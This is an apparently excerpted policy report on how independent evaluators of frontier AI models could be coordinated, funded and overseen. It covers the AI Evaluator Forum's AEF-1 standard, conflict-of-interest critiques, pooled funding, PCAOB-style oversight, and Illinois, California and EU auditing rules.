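The assessors could insist on this themselves, but they are in a weak position because each negotiates separately. An organisation that refuses a narrow scope may lose the work to one that accepts it, and the public would still get a narrow assessment.

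## The evaluators agree on common terms

Calder can impose narrow terms only if somebody accepts them. Suppose that five organisations are able to test its biology claim, and that each has a 30% chance of agreeing to do it in four days. If they decide independently, Calder has about an 83% chance of finding at least one willing to do so:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

If four of the five refuse to work with less than 20 business days, the chance falls to 30%. If all five refuse, Calder has to offer more time or release its model without an outside biology test. This is the basic case for letting the evaluators coordinate themselves. They stay separate organisations, but they agree on minimum terms and turn down work that doesn't meet them.

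The agreement would cover the conditions of the work and leave the conclusions to each specialist. Nobody would have to fit a virologist's judgement into a report by a lead auditor who can't follow the virology. The evaluators could also start now, without waiting for a new law or for a developer to organise the work.

Separate judgements are especially valuable when two teams study the same question. If each biology team misses one material failing in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss a given failing only 4% of the time. But readers benefit only if each team publishes its own report. If the teams had to agree on one text, the team that missed the failing might talk the other out of reporting it, or they might settle on a sentence vague enough for both to sign. With two reports, Calder's board can see the disagreement and ask what caused it. For example, one laboratory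 may have given its volunteers eight weeks and the other two days.

Publishing disagreements won't reveal the gaps between fields. Theft of the weights would undo Calder's biology safeguards even if the biology and security teams agreed on everything. The evaluators would need to read one another's findings as well as accept the same terms, and even then none of them would be responsible for the whole audit.

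### The AI Evaluator Forum

Evaluators have wanted common rules for some time. At an October 2024 workshop, Deb Raji, a researcher who has also worked as an auditor, complained that AI auditors had no protection against retaliation and that the audit process had little standardisation (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)*, 2024).

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, is the main attempt to supply such rules. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, founded and chairs it (Transluce, *Governance*). The Forum's chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, according to NPR. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and one of the Forum's sharpest critics, counts twelve member organisations in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The members he discusses include METR; the Center for Democracy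 and Technology, which campaigns for civil rights online; and Guidelight, which works on AI standards.

Transluce therefore helps set the terms for the whole field while negotiating its own contracts with developers. It knows first-hand where negotiations break down, but it also has a reason to prefer terms that it can get. This conflict of interest seems tolerable as long as the terms are public and other evaluators are free to hold out for stronger ones.

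### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum published its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviews the standard's rules on independence and finds gaps in most.

| Rule in AEF-1 | What it requires | What it leaves open |
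|---|---|---|
| Control (section 2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
| Conflicts of interest (section 2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation | The evaluator decides what is relevant, and a disclosed conflict is still a conflict |
| Ownership (section 2.4, point 3) | The evaluator discloses any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in it | Whether a competitor with a large stake should rule the evaluator out |
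| Employment (section 2.4, point 5) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Jobs that ended recently, past consulting and job offers |

AEF-1 sets a benchmark of at least 20 business days of access. An evaluator that can't get that long can still use the benchmark to show readers how far its access fell short of a figure it didn't set itself.

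AEF-1 also gives evaluators a common way to disclose their terms. Transluce plans to use the standard in its final report on OpenAI to document the conditions it worked under, which is a weaker commitment than meeting every condition in the standard. A report that cites AEF-1 may therefore not meet all of its conditions, so readers should check the answers in the checklist.

Control over publication depends on the contract as well as the standard. SecureBio's working principles, which the Forum cites as an early adoption of AEF-1, bar developers from removing unwelcome results. Transluce, however, had to accept OpenAI's ban on publishing results from internal-only models.

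Evaluators declare their own compliance, so if an evaluator overlooks a conflict, or honestly considers it irrelevant, the checklist will look the same as if no conflict existed.

### What the adopters have disclosed

The Forum cites two other early adoptions, a mental health evaluation by Transluce and METR's Frontier Risk Report. Together with SecureBio's principles, they cover quite different fields, but none focuses on whether thieves could steal a model's weights.

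METR also answered the standard's employment question in November 2026, when it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. It also disclosed that its team had some disagreements and uncertainty about this estimate.

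One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because job talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman objects to that answer, but he links to METR's own disclosures as his source for the talks, so METR seems to have told its readers about them even though the question didn't require it.

Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. A standard can require an evaluator to disclose that redactions were made, but readers would still not have the missing numbers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the information was commercially sensitive and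 could also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Both reasons are plausible, but they favour the same cuts, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text the safety reason alone would justify.

### The five conditions for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, within a week of the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to bring in embedded assessors, the Forum published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio, KORA and AVERI, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

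1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. Developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, no payment depends on the findings, and the evaluators keep full editorial control.
2. Each developer brings in several organisations across a range of priority risk areas, each with deep technical expertise. It encourages them to share where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees.
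3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can communicate promptly and without filtering with the company's board. Developers can request redactions only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue even if the company dislikes the result.
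5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data can stay off limits.

The second condition is the closest the evaluators have come to a plan for a multi-domain audit. It would give Calder separate specialists for hacking, biology, theft and child safety, and let them disagree in public. But the letter doesn't specify which risk areas have priority or who decides. If Calder decides, it could hire five excellent teams to study loss of control and none to study child safety.

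Direct contact with the board matters most when time is short. Suppose Calder's biology team finds a serious flaw four days before the release, and its contact at the company is the manager responsible for releasing on time. That manager might pass the finding on at once or call it preliminary and schedule a meeting for the following week. If the team can write to the board directly, it can report the flaw whatever the manager decides.

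OpenAI told NPR in November that embedded evaluations had no standards, according to a story carried by Boise State Public Radio. This was probably right if OpenAI meant standards that developers had accepted. But the Forum's conditions had been public for two months, so OpenAI at least had a draft to work from.

Three of Transluce's leaders (its chief executive, its chief scientist and Stosz) signed the letter two months before Transluce agreed to OpenAI's pilot. The agreement largely meets the letter's conditions on payment, editorial control and contact with a board committee, but falls short on access and publication. The letter describes its conditions as the minimum for credible embedded evaluation, so the pilot doesn't meet the standard the three leaders endorsed.

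Transluce can reasonably argue that if it had refused, the public would have learned nothing from it, and OpenAI might have chosen an evaluator less open about the restrictions. It also published the shortfalls before it started. But every evaluator can make the same argument about every contract, and the next developer will know that even the Forum's founder accepts less than the letter recommends. The letter contains demands of companies but no promise by evaluators to turn down work. On this evidence, the evaluators agree on the terms they want but have not yet agreed which contracts to refuse.

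### Do the independence rules work?

Bak-Coleman objects to more than the wording of AEF-1. His first post, in November 2026, describes a pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight. Much of the charitable money comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good per dollar and have long worried about AI.

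Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should imagine that METR had published every detail of a potential conflict, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this useful test to the whole field and thinks many people would trust the assessments less. He asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators' money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving".

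People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he read before writing the second post. Their reply was the standard itself, so that is the document to compare with his objections.

His objection about employment is the strongest. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within the 48 months before an author submits a paper, whereas AEF-1's question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health evaluation, which tested GPT-4o.

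Bak-Coleman is slightly unfair to the standard here. Section 2.4 begins with a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a recent job at the company under review surely counts as one. But people tend to disclose only what a form asks about. The Forum could fix most of this by adding two questions, one about the past four years and one about job talks. Disclosure would take little effort, while excluding everyone with such a history would rule out many of the people who know how to test these systems, because they have worked for developers.

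Goodfire is his example of a competitor's influence. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify Goodfire because of it. The public announcements don't specify whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example shows only a gap in the rules. American cardiologists have a stricter rule that would be easy to adopt. Experts with a tie to a competing manufacturer can discuss a treatment guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Calder's auditors could similarly let an expert with a conflict of interest help design a test but not help decide the conclusion.

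Family ties are another gap in the checklist. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then assesses that developer. None of the specific questions would reveal this, although the general duty to disclose might.

The rules also mostly leave out donors' stakes. Section 2.2 covers control by the developer, so it doesn't apply to a donor who owns a large share of the developer. If that donor supports an evaluator through a charity, the evaluator has to mention it only if it decides that the general duty applies. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that he is concerned more with the structure, and whether the public can trust it, than with anyone's intentions. Evidence of good behaviour therefore can't easily refute his argument,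 but the argument also doesn't show that a donor changed a finding. Publishing each large donor's stake in the developer, and the share of the evaluator's budget that the donor provides, would let readers judge for themselves.

Donors may matter more to a multi-domain audit through the fields they choose to support. If most of them worry about losing control of AI, there could be six organisations that test for scheming and one that tests for grooming, even if all seven are honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people.

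The last objection is that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to be lenient this year. A checklist can't do much about this, because the evaluator has no invitation to disclose yet. Transluce, for example, still has to settle the details of its follow-up assessment with OpenAI. The letter's fourth condition covers retaliation, but a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back can say it wanted different expertise this time. A better safeguard would be for Calder to grant access to its next three models in the original contract, before it sees any results.

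### Who pays the auditors

After the September pledges, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem, "as always, is money". According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), most of the evaluators are small nonprofits, and nobody had settled how to fund the work the companies now wanted from them.

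The simplest way to fund an audit is to charge the company being audited. Financial auditing works this way, with mixed results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They add that research on financial auditing finds a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management, even when there is no fraud. In response to Enron, the United States barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, though companies still pay the fee.

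Calder could copy both rules, but a small laboratory might still hesitate to write a harsh report. If Calder's fee made up 40% of its income, the laboratory would know how much it might lose. Large accounting firms have less of this problem because they can survive losing a client.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need a fee from the company it assesses, but it can still have other ties to that company. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its assessments, NDTV reports, but developers give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens can be a substantial gift, since ten attempts at one of AISI's cyber ranges can use a billion of them. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too small and too unpredictable to support a whole profession.

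They propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at about $10–50 million per company:

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They consider this roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. Even $10 million would pay for up to ten audits at AAL-2, or at least 16 at AAL-1, according to cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues. The estimate of what the levy would raise is rough. It seems to count all of a company's capital spending, although the levy would apply only to the part for general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, so a levy on total computing costs would be fairer.

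Developers have pooled money before. With philanthropic partners, they set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki. The Frontier Model Forum announced a new round of grantees in December 2025. But the fund gives grants for research, and its total since 2023 is only about what one company would pay at the bottom of the proposed range.

Most importantly, the fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. If Calder paid into the pool but still picked its own biology laboratory, laboratories would still compete to please Calder. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and that assessors meet entry requirements. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

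They would rotate assessors after a fixed period, as Britain requires listed companies to do with their auditors. Evaluators would then have less reason to be lenient to keep their access, since they would have to leave anyway. Rotation would be hard to arrange in biology, where there may be only a few qualified laboratories, and each new laboratory would need time to learn how Calder's systems work.

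The fund would also rely on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Those companies would suggest the first members, provide most of the money, and be free to stop paying after a bad report unless they had signed up for several years. The fund also couldn't make Calder show its team anything, even if the team was excellent.

### What a voluntary forum cannot do

The evaluators' coordination also cannot compel developers to cooperate. In October 2026, according to Mother Jones, METR proposed that outsiders who run independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI agreed to narrower access, and the Forum had no power to change that. A developer that rejects AEF-1 altogether loses some credibility but breaks no law.

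The Forum can't assign work either. If five members want to study Calder's training runs and none wants to study child safety, the Forum has no budget or authority to send someone. It could still publish a table showing which risks outsiders had examined at each developer, under what conditions, and which risks no outsider had examined. This would take a few days' work and might embarrass a developer into filling the gaps.

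Evaluators would be difficult to discipline even with the Forum's full support. The Forum could presumably expel a member that hid a conflict of interest, but evaluators don't need its permission to work, and a developer might welcome one that had fallen out with the others. The letter's signatories seem to recognise this, since they want conditions like theirs to be codified and enforced and describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader oversight.

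Firmer coordination may also carry legal risk. If competing evaluators jointly refuse to work for a developer until it improves its terms, a court could treat the refusal as an illegal boycott, and nonprofit status would not necessarily protect them. Publishing a standard and separately deciding whether to insist on it is probably safer legally, but it also makes it easier for any one evaluator to accept terms below the standard.

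## A public or publicly backed body oversees the auditors

Unlike a voluntary forum, a body with legal powers could make Calder grant access, send a team to a neglected field and bar a dishonest evaluator from working. It could also end shopping around for an easy audit by setting a minimum testing time for every licensed laboratory, so that none would have to worry about losing the job to a less careful competitor.

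An inspector who reads many audits could also notice a problem that one lead auditor misses every time, which no developer could see from its own report. A public body could share scarce expertise more widely by employing three virologists to check every biology laboratory in the country.

A private organisation could police the auditors under government supervision, a state could license or register them, or a government could itself test AI systems for the most dangerous abilities. Each arrangement already exists somewhere, at least in part.

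### The overseer of financial auditors as a model

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It is a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. An accounting firm has to register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies pay for most of the PCAOB's work through a compulsory fee, so a company can't withhold its share after an unwelcome inspection.

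Inspectors don't repeat whole audits. They pick some of them and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Even a modest sample can catch a careless firm. Suppose auditors complete 50 AI audits a year, inspectors choose 10 at random, and one careless firm did five of the 50. The chance that the inspectors pick at least one of its audits is:

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.69

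Over two years, it rises to about 90%. But the inspector also has to recognise that a biology test was badly designed, which is harder than picking the file, so the overseer would need specialists in every field it inspects.

A single general licence would be of little use to Calder, because an organisation that is excellent at breaking into networks might hold the same licence as one that tests whether chatbots help adults groom children. A better system would add specialty endorsements, like the ratings on a pilot's licence that show which aircraft the pilot may fly. There could be endorsements for hacking tests, biology, child safety and leading an audit. The biology endorsement might require secure storage for hazardous questions, and the child-safety endorsement might require clinicians on the team. A lead auditor could then hire from a list, and anyone could see which fields had too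 few names on it. The endorsements would have to stay fairly broad, because if the overseer split biology into six specialties and only one laboratory qualified for each, Calder would have no choice of laboratory.

The PCAOB's history suggests that a body overseeing auditors can be vulnerable to capture even with legal safeguards. By law, exactly two of its five members must be current or former accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. KPMG still hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. In 2019, it paid $50 million to settle charges that included this conduct. An AI overseer would probably have a worse problem, because laboratories and developers want to hire the same people who can inspect a biology test.

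A compulsory fee protects an overseer from pressure by companies that object to its work, but politicians can still threaten to close it. In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the plan failed in the Senate.

Such a body can start work sooner than critics often claim if it has existing standards to adopt. Congress passed the law creating the PCAOB in July 2002, and the PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms the following year. It could start that quickly because it adopted the accounting profession's standards. An AI overseer could borrow AEF-1's rules on access and independence, but there is no accepted definition of "serious help" with a biological weapon.

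### Standards that a board keeps up to date

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing those definitions once would not be enough. They consider fixed standards for AI audits actively harmful because such standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT's underlying model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the product then gained the ability to read and generate images, so a safety standard written for the 2022 product would have been useless by the end of 2023.

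Some changes that make a standard inadequate happen outside the model. In early 2023, developers released AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a multi-step plan. Models that had seemed able only to produce text could now act a little like agents, and nobody had tested them for it. A model that is no help to a bioterrorist today could also become dangerous if somebody releases a better tool for designing biological molecules.

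Manheim and colleagues want a standing board that keeps revising audit methods. Developers, auditors, governments and people harmed by AI would have a say in its work. The board would have auditors examine how a company builds its models as well as the finished product, because tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the model. Auditors would also look at safety culture, as assessors in aviation do when they ask employees how important safety is to their work.

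The argument is convincing for test content. AISI's suite of small hacking tasks is already too easy for the best models, so a standard that named that suite would need replacing. The argument is much less convincing for conduct rules. A ban on paying auditors by result doesn't become obsolete when a new model comes out, so there is no harm in setting it now.

Constant revision can also confuse the people who read the audits. If the board changes the cyber threshold in April, Calder's directors can't easily compare the January audit with the June one. The board could reduce the confusion by numbering each version of the threshold and having auditors report against both the old and new versions for a few months.

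### Three state laws

No American body has the PCAOB's full set of powers over AI auditors, but two states have enacted parts of such a system. In July 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) made audits compulsory for the largest developers. In September, California enacted two laws about auditors, *SB 813* (final text at GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (text at CalMatters, 2026).

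| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year | Hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later |
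| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency, and auditors that choose to apply | The agency sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing them. Designated organisations report each year on their methods and funding. | The agency's deadline is 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law | Register with the state, follow rules on independence and competence, and include certain things in every report | 1 January 2029 |

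The first Illinois audits could begin on the day California's criteria are due, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before any state has designated any auditors.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois requires independent audits, unlike California and New York, the other two states with frontier AI safety laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

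The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report names everyone who took part, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois law therefore requires a lead auditor, but the Act's audit rules don't specify that person's responsibility to readers for subcontractors' work.

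The audit would cover some of Calder's four claims better than others. The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Its list of causes includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the biology claim fits. The theft claim fits too, because the developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights. The list includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human supervision, so the Act may not cover help for a human hacker. It almost certainly doesn't cover the claim about minors.

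A more basic limitation is that the auditor checks compliance with a framework that Calder writes, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities. If Calder set the biology threshold so high that no model could reach it, an honest auditor might still have to conclude that Calder had complied. Calder must publish the framework, so outsiders could criticise the threshold, but the Act does not require the auditor to conclude that the model is safe.

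TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the law would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported. Representative Daniel Didech, who backed the bill, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His reply addresses the supply of auditors but not the lack of standards. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and frontier AI has none. In 2028, two competent auditors could examine the same developer, choose different criteria and reach opposite conclusions.

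Illinois also leaves auditors largely unsupervised. The audit rules don't require auditors to be licensed or provide for inspecting them. The state enforces the law against developers instead. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenues of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least that much, so a developer could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to commission a good audit. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

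The Act may help auditors indirectly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it, and some employees can also contact a state hotline. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a Calder engineer might be afraid to talk to an auditor but could still report concerns through one of these channels.

### California regulates the auditors

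SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that in an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. A body applying for designation would have had to explain how it would deal with risks from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and autonomous models. If somebody sued a developer over a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

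That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators replaced it with a proposal for a state commission, which they later dropped as well. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more demanding one for best practice.

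In the final law, the Government Operations Agency decides what qualifies an auditor as an independent verification organisation. It has to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company. It also has to write procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as false statements in an audit report or poor cybersecurity. Nobody has to hire a designated organisation, which is why the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A completed audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

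The law doesn't mention separate designations for separate fields. But applicants must list the methods they propose to use, so the agency could base specialty endorsements on those lists. This would be sensible, because otherwise a laboratory that earned its designation in biology could advertise it when bidding for child-safety work.

The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who know things about testing that few outsiders do. Competition between the companies won't prevent capture, however, because Calder and its rivals all benefit from criteria that are easy to meet. The groups must include AI safety experts as well, and the agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Publishing who proposed each criterion would make quiet lobbying harder.

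AB 1405 is stricter because it bars unregistered auditors from doing the work. It also closes some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Nobody taking part in an audit may negotiate for a job with the audited company. An auditor can't assign anyone who had a significant role at the company in the audited work during the previous 12 months. An organisation also can't audit its own work, so one that had helped a developer correct its training, as Goodfire does for OpenAI, couldn't then conduct a covered audit of those corrections.

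Two of the law's rules are especially useful when several specialists work on one audit. The team must collectively have any specialised expertise the subject requires, so an accounting firm without a biologist shouldn't accept a biology audit. The report must also disclose anything in scope that the auditors did not assess and any important gaps in their access.

These rules apply only to a "covered AI audit", which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If Calder hires a laboratory to check a voluntary promise about biology, the laboratory may not need to register. Licensed accounting firms can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but it makes compliance easiest for firms that, in Brown's view, often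 lack technical depth.

The registry is also much weaker than PCAOB-style inspection. Auditors supply most of the information in it. The agency may investigate complaints, and it can remove an auditor after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem. But the law doesn't require anyone to inspect audits routinely, and bad audits may produce few complaints because a developer has little reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient and the public sees little of the evidence.

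Even this limited scheme costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5–10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. Split equally, $5 million a year would be $100,000 each for 50 auditors, which could drive out small nonprofits, or $5,000 each for 1,000 auditors. There could be 1,000 auditors because the law covers ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models, but a fee that rises with an auditor's income would be safer than an equal split.

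### What may come next in California and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked a group of experts to consider stronger measures. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they were due to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require the most advanced developers to have embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Such standards would also make the Illinois law more useful, since auditors working under it could adopt them.

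Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told the station that evaluators had confided to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Neither California law removes this pressure, because developers still choose and pay their auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She favours a pooled fund with money from governments as well as companies, which Anthropic has also endorsed.

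Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan argues the opposite, that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing just for show. They may both be right, depending on what the law requires. A rule that only requires Calder to "have an audit" lets it choose the cheapest one available. A rule that specifies which fields the audit must cover and how much time and access the auditors get makes that harder, though it still can't make Calder's engineers candid.

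The Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. It has some support from both parties: Republican Jay Obernolte supports it, and Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it in September. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled. Unless Congress acts, the country will have only a few state laws and the voluntary White House Accord.

The state laws are fairly similar so far. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that apart from the audit, Illinois generally follows California and New York. SB 813 also requires California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Calder may be able to use one body of evidence in several states, but this will get harder as more states pass their own versions.

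### When the government should do the audit itself

Some tests may be too sensitive or too important to leave to a private firm, even one that a state regulates well. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing auditing regimes, mostly American, to identify such tests. The regimes cover the certification of aircraft, radio devices and medical software; cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity networks and government contractors; company accounts and financial securities; and large online platforms.

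Stein and colleagues split an audit into three stages: designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. Stein and colleagues scored each industry on its risks and on how hard those risks are to check, then compared the scores with how involved public bodies are.

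Their three-step logic starts with an audit's "criticality". An audit is more critical if the information is sensitive, if checking the company's claims is expensive, if the risks are poorly understood, and if a failure could badly hurt people outside the company. The more critical the audit, the stronger the case for having a public body do it or appoint the auditors. A market with few companies also favours public auditors, partly because there are fewer audits to carry out.

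The second step is to assess efficiency, which matters more when criticality is low. This means comparing who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them at a reasonable cost. In the third step, the government matches each part of the audit to a suitable auditor. For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. A private market under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security.

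For Calder, this would mean a government team tests the unfiltered model for hacking and biology capabilities. A private firm could interview managers and check release procedures. Private specialists could also run most of the conversations with simulated children, but only people with legal authorisation could test for illegal images.

The theft claim is harder to assign to either a public or a private auditor. Stein and colleagues would mostly leave security to private auditors, because other industries have plenty of experience with such audits. But if the criterion names a foreign intelligence service, a government agency may know much more than any firm about how that service works. The public body could write a secret description of the attacker, and cleared private testers could then try to break in as that attacker would.

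The nine cases show who audits what, but they don't establish which arrangement works best. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the risks. Aviation gives reason for caution, because the US regulator had delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Formal public involvement achieves little if the regulator has too few experts to question what the company tells it.

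Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff, based on rough comparisons with other industries. The testing alone might need fewer. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and a team of five spends 20 business days on each of three fields:

6 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 20 = 7,200 working days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 33 people. The government would also need people to design the tests, run secure computers, watch for changes after release and inspect private auditors, so a total in the low hundreds is plausible. Hiring them is harder, because AI companies can usually pay more. Stein and colleagues recommend funding the work from both public budgets and industry fees, which could pay for better salaries.

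### The European Union's powers

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body the power to examine AI models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk, or when the company's documents don't settle whether the company complies. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission's AI Office handles this work and, since August 2026, has been able to seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

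The European Commission also set up a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. Its members come from different disciplines, so the AI Office can in principle find a biologist for one investigation and a security expert for the next. The office can investigate when it sees signs of a problem, but it does not audit every developer each year.

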